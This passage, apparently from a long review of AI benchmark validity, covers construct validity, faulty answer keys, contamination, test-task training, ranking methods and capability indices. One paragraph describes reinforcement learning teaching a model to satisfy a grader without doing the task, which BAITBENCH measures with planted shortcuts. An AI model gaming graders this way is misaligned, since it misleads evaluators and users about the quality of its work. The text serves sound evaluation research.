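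Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and 53% offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

These percentages are approximate. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate: 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, and those benchmarks may be better or worse.

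Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to developers:

1. Define the ability and say what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability, and control for other skills the task requires.
3. Choose questions that represent the full range of possible ones.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Check for contamination and keep some questions private.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
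7. Analyse the errors models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems meant to test reasoning. A model can fail one of these problems by misreading the story, choosing the wrong steps or multiplying incorrectly. The model could instead answer with an expression such as "12 × 37 + 5" for the scoring program to calculate, which would remove multiplication mistakes. To separate the other two causes, they suggest rating how much reading and how much logic each problem requires. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, but that the claim that it tests "logical reasoning" needs more support.

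### Can a finite test measure general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argues that no dataset can measure a general ability such as "language understanding", so a benchmark that followed all eight recommendations would still not meet its objection. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are an arbitrary collection, including one for carrots, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

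The paper starts from the fact that general abilities are open-ended. Understanding language, for example, requires knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit. But a dataset is a finite selection that particular people made for particular reasons. The creators of GLUE, a benchmark for "general language understanding", asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped many of them for practical reasons such as licensing problems and complicated formats. No theory of language guided the selection. ImageNet was supposed to cover the visual world, but 45% of its images came from the United States and about 1% from China. The paper argues that adding more tasks or images wouldn't solve the problem.

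This is a good argument against treating a high GLUE score as proof of language understanding, but it doesn't show that a finite test can't provide evidence of a general ability. A poll of 1,000 people can describe the opinions of a whole country because the pollster can draw a random sample from a list of its residents. But there is no list of all reasoning tasks to sample from, so a larger test may only repeat the biases of a smaller one.

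Another way to support a general claim is to check whether the test predicts success on tasks its developers didn't choose. Salaudeen and colleagues note that training methods which raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to help on new tasks, although models with high scores aren't always reliable in practice. Benchmarks are therefore useful for choosing between training methods, even if nobody can say exactly which ability they measure.

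The critics still want developers to use benchmarks for specific tasks with a clear purpose, but to study broader abilities in other ways, such as by analysing errors or removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

### Three accounts of validity

Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about what it means for a test to measure an ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts.

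**The causal account.** *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, argues that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. On this account, the olympiad score measures reasoning only if the model has a reasoning ability that causes it to get the problems right.

Freiesleben thinks the causal account is too demanding for language models. It isn't clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving as if it did. Researchers who study the insides of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. A strict defender of the account could reply that, without such a mechanism, nobody should claim to measure reasoning. Freiesleben considers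 this too restrictive because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do.

Samuel Messick, and later Kane (2013) in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. A law firm that wanted to use olympiad scores to choose a model for checking contracts would have to write out and support every inference between the scores and that decision. The same scores could be valid for choosing a maths tutor even if they were invalid for this purpose.

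This avoids the question of what exists inside the model. But it also makes validity very broad by including the ethical and practical consequences of using the test. Freiesleben's main objection is that the approach doesn't explain what reasoning is. He notes that Kane accepts that claims about theoretical abilities usually need a theory of how those abilities relate to one another.

Cronbach and Meehl define an ability by its relations to other abilities and to observable behaviour, and call this set of relations a *nomological network*. For example, psychologists expect people who reason well to have good working memory, but not necessarily high emotional intelligence. If scores on a reasoning test match these expectations, they support the claim that the test measures reasoning.

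Freiesleben prefers this account because it gives "reasoning" a definite meaning without requiring proof of a mechanism. He recommends that researchers describe the network, build a benchmark for each narrow task in it, combine the results into scores for broader abilities, and then check whether the correlations match the network. If they don't, either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because the methods for designing them are still immature.

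Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", and that psychologists can rarely identify an attribute clearly from its relations to other attributes alone. Freiesleben answers that psychology's networks of relations are thin partly because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas researchers can easily give a model hundreds. If reasoning has a cause inside the model, that cause should also produce the expected correlations, so checking for them is necessary even on Borsboom's account.

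Fitting the network isn't sufficient, though, because a larger model might do better on tests of both reasoning and working memory even if the two have no special connection. Researchers can also revise the network until it fits the data, so a match is much better evidence if they wrote down their expectations beforehand. The network account is the most practical way to start studying an ability, but a buyer with a specific purpose needs Kane's approach, because a well-defined measure of reasoning could still be a poor way to choose a contract checker.

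### Testing validity with data

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight of the benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

The rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched those on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched those on other reasoning benchmarks, which casts doubt on the last premise in the olympiad argument. When the researchers separated benchmarks scored by a language model from all others, a shared scoring method, but not a shared subject, predicted similar rankings.

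But the method can distinguish some abilities from others. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of *over-refusal*, which penalise a model for refusing harmless ones, as those tests' designers intended.

Reasoning and knowledge may be different abilities even though the benchmarks don't separate them. Height and vocabulary are different traits, but they are strongly correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Developers may likewise improve reasoning and knowledge together with each new model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, so their result shows only that the benchmarks don't distinguish the two abilities among these models.

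Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to account for one likely cause, model size. The data covered 4,395 models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly reasoning tasks. Kearns used *factor analysis* to look for a small number of hidden abilities, or factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together.

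A standard analysis found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns argues that it mostly reflects the number of parameters. A new analysis included model size and assumed that the relation between ability and score was S-shaped rather than linear. It found three main factors instead of one, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of several steps.

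The results don't fully support this explanation. Kearns also ran a version with the S-shaped curve but without model size, and got nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Changing the curve was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor. Directly removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained.

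The new analysis also predicted scores on tasks left out of it more accurately than a rival method, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.47. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) looks for hidden abilities in the answers to individual questions. It uses *item response theory*, a method from psychological testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. The data came from 100 models and more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. The program found two main dimensions without using any information about what each benchmark was for. Ai2 identifies these dimensions as safety and general reasoning.

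Most benchmarks lined up with their stated purpose, but BBQ, a test of social bias, didn't. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and almost not at all with safety. Desai and colleagues independently found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than a bias test. One BBQ-style question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. So when a developer reports a better BBQ score as evidence of less bias, the model may only have become better at reasoning.

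BenchMIRT also shows that a single score can combine different things. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Most of its questions were closely related to safety, but those asking for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, were much less so. To check the method, Ai2 used it to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, without having seen that model's answer to it. The predictions were correct 79% of the time, compared with 70% for simple guesses based on the model's average score on the benchmark.

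The two dimensions partly reflect the choice of benchmarks, since Ai2 included six for reasoning and ten for safety. Adding several tests of creative writing might have produced a third dimension. All the models also dated from March 2025 or earlier.

The statistics don't show what the dimensions represent either. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also found that one dimension was too few to explain the answers to HarmBench, but couldn't determine what the additional dimensions were. Researchers still have to read the questions and decide what they have in common.

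### Do human abilities carry over to AI systems?

The counting failures in the International AI Safety Report show that we can't safely infer from a model's success at maths olympiad problems that it can count the objects in a picture. People reasonably make that inference about a person who did well at an olympiad, but they are relying on their experience with people.

Kearns argues against applying a theory of human abilities directly to language models. Unlike people, models train on huge collections of text that may include the test, and their scores rise predictably with a known design feature such as the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmark tasks into categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human cognitive abilities, but couldn't get those categories to fit the data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response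 Theory for AI Evaluation?* that standard statistical methods from item response theory may not carry over either, because benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which they were developed.

Freiesleben would still start from the human theory. He agrees that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in models than in humans, and cites studies suggesting that models can combine strong reasoning with weak working memory. But people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers mean by it, so he wants the technical definition to start from that sense and change only when the evidence requires it.

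This seems sensible as long as researchers treat the human theory as a hypothesis. Even if the expected correlations appeared, though, they wouldn't show that a model has the whole set of abilities a person would have. Here are invented scores for three models:

| | Olympiad problems | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 10% |
| Model B | 70% | 15% |
| Model C | 90% | 20% |

The correlation between the two tests is perfect, because each improvement on one comes with a proportional improvement on the other. But Model C, the best at both, fails four out of five counting tasks, so even a perfect correlation doesn't show that any model does well.

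An evaluator who wants to claim that a model "reasons well" in the ordinary sense therefore has to test the easy parts of reasoning too, even those that would waste time in a human exam. Bean and colleagues recommend including questions that target known weaknesses of language models, such as the same problem in several different wordings. Exam writers rarely check whether a person who can solve a problem can solve it again with the names changed, because people nearly always can, but an evaluator has to test whether a model can.

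## Faulty questions, leaked answers and training for the test

A benchmark can test the right ability under good conditions and still give misleading scores. The answer key may be wrong for some questions, the answers may have leaked into a model's training data, or a developer may have trained its model on the same kind of question. Each problem needs its own remedy because each can occur without the others. A leak can make scores misleading even when every question is correct, and a model can be unusually well prepared without having seen any of the test questions.

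### Faulty questions and graders

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the problems were the cause. In its audit, described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

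About a third of the 138 problems had tests that were too strict. In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Another 19% had tests that checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3, a strong model, did not solve consistently. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The audit would have missed most problems with the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions, because o3 would have passed those consistently.

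OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

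If that is right, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

Other benchmarks also have grading errors that make scores too high or too low. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips, overestimated correctness by about 31% because it checked too few unusual inputs. OSWorld, a test of computer use, underestimated performance on its browser tasks by 28% because the websites had changed and its grading program no longer worked on them.

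Humanity's Last Exam has errors in its answer key. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, used one of its agents and outside experts to check 321 chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later checked a health-focused set of questions and found an error rate of 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as wrong.

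The way the exam's creators selected questions probably contributed to the errors. They kept only questions that leading models had failed, and a correct response to a question with a wrong key is always marked as a failure. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. If the models correctly answer 90% of the other 950, only 95 of those remain, along with all 50 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 34%.

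Wrong keys do the most damage when scores are close to the maximum. The table shows two invented models on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 6% of which have wrong keys:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 940 sound questions | 931 | 912 |
| Answers that match the wrong key on the 60 faulty questions | 2 | 30 |
| Published score | 93.3% | 94.2% |

Model A makes 9 mistakes on the sound questions and Model B makes 28, but B gets the higher score. B may share some of the question writers' misconceptions, or it may have been trained on the answer key. It even scores higher than a perfect model, which would get 94.0%. Of the 67 questions that A appears to get wrong, 58 are errors in the benchmark. Faulty questions matter much less when models are further apart, because they can reverse the order only if the gap on the sound questions is less than about six points.

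According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI's 2026 audit of FrontierMath found errors in 42% of the problems, and fixing them raised scores but left rankings broadly similar. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch AI corrected about 135 problems and dropped about 12, leaving 338.

Rechecking every question takes a lot of work, so Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* uses the pattern of models' answers to decide which ones experts should review. For example, if the best models tend to miss a question that weaker models get right, the answer key may be wrong. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method ranked as most suspicious were faulty. The method is less likely to catch a wrong key if every model is marked wrong, because the question then looks the same as a very hard one.

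In October 2026 Epoch AI also began auditing other developers' benchmarks. Stewart (2026) reports in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's Benchmark Reviews are meant to be a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. The reviews classify each benchmark as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge.

### Leaked answers

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because developers train models on web pages, and many benchmarks are on the web. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reuse questions from existing tests or exams, which may have been online for years. Nothing in the training process reveals contamination. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the training error falls and the test score rises, just as they would if the model had really improved.

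In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information about roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark, with up to 15 rounds of questions for each. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem after seeing only its identification number.

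This is strong evidence that all three had trained on some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. It also shows how faulty questions make leaks worse, because when a test requires a name that the question doesn't mention, memory helps more than skill.

**Searching the training data.** Developers can look for long sequences of words that appear in both the training data and the test, for near-duplicates, and for questions that mean the same thing in different words. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) used all three checks to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, or about five million pairs.

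Developers also have to decide how much overlap between training and test data to accept. For its Tülu 3 models, AllenAI excluded any training dataset that overlapped with more than 2% of its test suite, according to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026). If every test item counts equally, a 2% overlap could add at most two points to the overall score, but that can be enough to change the ranking of models with close scores. Several datasets just under the limit could together add more than two points.

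Searching training data for matching words won't catch a paraphrased test question, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes. *Soft Contamination* argues that training on reworded test questions can also improve a model's answers to the rest of the test, an effect it calls "shallow generalization". Outsiders can't run any of these searches without the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that most models have no published figures on the overlap between their training data and test questions.

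**Writing a parallel test.** Outsiders can instead write new questions that closely match the old ones. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand problems similar in style and difficulty to the school maths problems in GSM8K. Some families of models scored clearly lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

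This method depends on the two tests being equally hard. If the new problems are slightly harder, every model will score lower on them, so a drop that affects only some models is better evidence of a leak than one that affects them all.

Testing a model on text written after its training prevents leaks, because that text can't have been in the training data. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) measured prediction error this way, using about 54,000 documents from 2025 and only models released before then. The protection is temporary, since the next generation of models may train on those documents. A new exam question can also be very similar to an old one that the model has seen.

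Information about a test can leak even if none of its questions are in the training data. If a developer tests hundreds of versions of a model on the same questions and keeps the best, the winning version will have been chosen partly because it happened to suit those questions. Some developers have done something similar on public voting leaderboards by trying several versions privately and publishing only the best result.

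### Training on the same kind of task

A developer that expects its model to face multiple-choice tests can train it on other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They don't consider it cheating, because no test questions leak and the training may make the model more useful. But models are hard to compare when some have had much more of this training than others.

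Training for the test can be indirect. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scored web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and trained models on the most similar tenth of the text, which improved their results.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of training on 56 models. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such practices. With the same training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test.

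Memorised test questions could also have explained the original lead, so the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These normally check which of four possible answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and in that format the newer models had no advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. If memorised answers explained the lead, the newer models should have done better in both formats.

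With equal test preparation, newer models were only modestly better than older models trained with the same amount of compute. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress in those years may therefore be the result of test preparation.

However, a lead that disappears after extra training may still have reflected a real difference in ability. If one of two students already knows calculus and both then take a full calculus course, they may get the same mark, even though the first student knew more at the start. The practice material for GSM8K contained about 200 million tokens, enough to teach a model some mathematics as well as the format of the test. The experiment with formats makes the conclusion more secure for MMLU.

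Wang and Heckel (2026) gave models much less help in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Each model practised on one question with a known answer and then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. It answered each question several times, and the training program rewarded the most common answer.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other developers had trained further to improve reasoning. In the published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. The gap almost disappeared after the practice. Since the practice included only one correct answer, it probably didn't teach the original model much new mathematics. But one version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model, kept its lead, so further training can add real ability.

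Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to satisfy a grader without doing the task, because it rewards whatever the grader accepts. A model trained on thousands of programming tasks may learn to handle only the cases that tests usually check. It will then do well on benchmarks with similar tests but worse when a person reviews the work. BAITBENCH measures this tendency by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Stricter graders help, but evaluators also need to look at how the model got its result.

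### Can the ranking be right if the scores are wrong?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, agrees with most criticisms of benchmarks but argues that benchmarks can still rank models correctly. According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test questions hidden. Instead, they posted the questions online and competed on the same ones for years, yet the field made real progress.

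Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another, while absolute scores don't. To test this, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main image-recognition designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

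Those designs were all trained on the same data, but language models aren't, so Hardt proposes giving them the same preparation before testing. Zhang and colleagues did this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The average across pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 without the preparation to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time without the preparation and 88% with it. For the two maths benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

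The result also strengthens the case for using pretraining loss as a research tool. For models without post-training, prediction error before the preparation was a good guide to their ranking after it, with an average τ of 0.78, compared with only 0.51 for post-trained models.

These experiments are good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But none of the models tested had more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests. The method is also hard to apply to the leading models. Some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, and many newer benchmarks don't come with practice questions.

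The choice of practice questions matters too. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, its score on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16 points between sources. Results from their own method varied by less than one point, but evaluators can use it only if they can train the model.

Hardt asks whether we would prefer a worse student who prepared well for the exam or a better student who prepared less. A company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work should choose the equivalent of the better student, but one that will use the model as it is should choose whichever model does the job better now, because preparation that helps with the job is an advantage. Zhang and colleagues accept this and propose their method as an addition to ordinary testing.

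A ranking also can't show whether a model is good enough or safe enough. The least dangerous of ten models may still be able to help someone build a weapon. The ranking itself can be wrong if models have similar scores near the top of a benchmark with faulty questions. Equal preparation wouldn't have helped Model A, because it lost points for correct answers.

### Private and renewed tests

Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so OpenAI recommends investing in benchmarks that experts write privately. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. FutureHouse was able to audit Humanity's Last Exam because it had the questions and answers. The full FrontierMath dataset is private, so the public had to rely on Epoch AI to find and correct the errors in 42% of its problems.

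A private test also becomes less private with use. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, an evaluator has to send the company the questions and trust it not to keep them. The company wouldn't have the answers, but it could pay experts to work them out.

Replacing the questions regularly makes leaks less useful. But a new set may be harder or easier than the last, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Evaluators can deal with this by testing older models on the new questions, as Epoch AI did with some models after correcting FrontierMath.

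New questions also contain new mistakes, and finding them takes time. Gabor reports in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that the developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 spent an average of three hours of human review on each task. One participant in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* expects benchmarks to become more expensive as AI systems take on more impressive tasks, but thinks the results will also become more valuable.

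Benchmark developers can partly protect public questions by putting them behind a password or including a *canary string*, a unique code that lets AI developers find the file and remove it from their training data. A canary string works only if AI developers look for it.

A sensible compromise is to write one large set of questions, publish a random half and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then check the public half for mistakes and estimate roughly how many the private half contains. If a model does much better on the public half than on the private one, it has probably trained on the public questions. Once the private half is retired, the benchmark's developers can publish it too, so that outsiders can check whether the old scores were sound.

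## Putting many tests on one scale, and reading trends and gaps from it

Evaluators move on to harder benchmarks when models reach the top of existing tests or audits discredit those tests, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may never have answered the same questions. To compare such models, researchers combine the results of many tests into one number. Some fit a statistical scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while others average the scores or ask people to vote on pairs of answers.

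### How ECI links models that took different tests

ECI uses item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. BenchMIRT applied the theory to single questions, but ECI applies it to whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

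The slope determines how fast the score climbs around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. The same improvement on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, takes 13 points.

Here is how the formula can link two models with no test in common. The scores are invented, and both tests have a slope of 0.1:

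| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | – |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | – | 50% |

The middle model scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 20 points above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the hard test, which puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 30 points harder. The old model scores 50% on the easy test and the new model scores 50% on the hard test, so each model's capability equals the difficulty of the test it took, and the new model is 30 points more capable than the old one.

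The estimated gap depends entirely on the middle model. If that model had memorised some of the easy test's answers and should have scored only 80% on it, the true gap would be about 24 points. Real data has many such links between tests, but most of the possible scores are missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

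Epoch AI now calculates the index in four steps:

1. It puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, moves any extreme ones to 0.001 or 0.999, and keeps only models with at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It sees only the scores, not the models' release dates, developers or training compute.
3. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the program also fixes the average difficulty and the typical slope.
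4. The program produces thousands of plausible sets of values instead of one best set. Epoch AI rescales each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, then reports each model's average and a 90% range.

In Epoch AI's data from autumn 2025, the anchors are GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The October 2024 release, also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 133.6. The anchors have no error range because their values are fixed by definition, and every other model's range shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

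Test scores help illustrate the 20-point gap between the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On a set of mock maths-contest problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 7% and GPT-5 got 87%. On FrontierMath, they got 1% and 25%.

Epoch AI notes that new results can change the ECI values of old models, because the program refits everything at once. Two ECI values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same fit.

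### What happens near the top of a test

The formula also shows why a saturated benchmark is so uninformative. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1:

| Model's capability | Expected score | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 1 |
| 160 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 174 | 92% | 11 |
| 184 | 97% | 30 |

On this scale, a rise from 150 to 160 adds 23 percentage points to the score, while a rise from 174 to 184 adds only 5. The two rises are the same amount of progress on the scale because each multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by about 2.7.

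This offers an answer to the ImageNet puzzle. The error rate fell by about nine times as many percentage points between 2010 and 2012 as between 2015 and 2017, but measured by the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, the later improvement was about two-thirds as large as the earlier one. This assumes the curve holds up to 100% accuracy, which it won't if some photographs are mislabeled.

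Noise makes scores near the top of the range less useful for estimating capability. Suppose scores on this benchmark are typically off by 5 percentage points in the middle of the range. If noise shrinks towards the ends as Epoch AI assumes, a score of 50% locates a model's capability to within about 2 points (one standard deviation), a score of 92% to within 3.6, and a score of 99% only to within 10.

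Faulty questions limit how much capability a benchmark can measure. If 6% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 94%, which the formula converts to a capability of about 178. A much better model would get the same estimate. Harder benchmarks can correct this, if they exist. There is a similar problem at the bottom of the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have yet done well on them.

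### Jumps that come from the metric

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the scoring rule demands an exact match, the chance of success is *p*<sup>10</sup>:

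| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As the first column increases steadily, the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics. One was exact match, and the other gave credit only when the right option was the model's top choice. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the curve became smooth. They also created artificial jumps in image-recognition networks' scores by choosing a harsh enough metric.

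Wei answered that exact match is often what matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. He added that smoother metrics hadn't let anyone predict when a jump would come. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that jumps gradually disappeared as they trained models more on the kind of task being tested.

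So a jump on one graph is weak evidence that anything changed suddenly inside the models. The change can still be sudden for users, because a company whose process needs ten correct steps in a row gets nothing from a model that manages only seven, even if the model is improving smoothly.

How quickly scores rise also depends on the benchmark's slope. On the older scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, leading models improved by 0.55 units a year and the two ECI anchors are about 0.84 units apart, so the pace was roughly 13 ECI points a year. At that pace, leading models would go from 20% to 80% in about a year on ARC-AGI, but in more than two and a half years on WeirdML. The same rate of improvement would therefore look like a breakthrough to someone who watched only ARC-AGI and like steady progress to someone who watched only WeirdML.

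### Weighted averages

A simpler method is to average the scores. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) gives the category scores of the model Mistral Large 4 as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is 26.05, and the published overall score is 26.0.

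Anyone can follow this calculation, and since every model takes the same tests, nobody has to estimate links between them. But the weights are a matter of judgement, and a bank and a hospital would reasonably choose different ones. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for individual professions. The index for finance and accounting gives 30% of the weight to carrying out office tasks and 25% to business knowledge.

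An average also treats a rise from 92% to 97% the same as one from 50% to 55%. As a test saturates, it adds almost the same amount to every leading model's average, so the organisers have to replace it. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 and replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a smaller selection of questions in October, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

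Each replacement breaks the series. In June 2026, version 4.1 introduced harder tests and gave more weight to agentic tasks. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) preserves the scores from just before the change, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the new ones:

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 |
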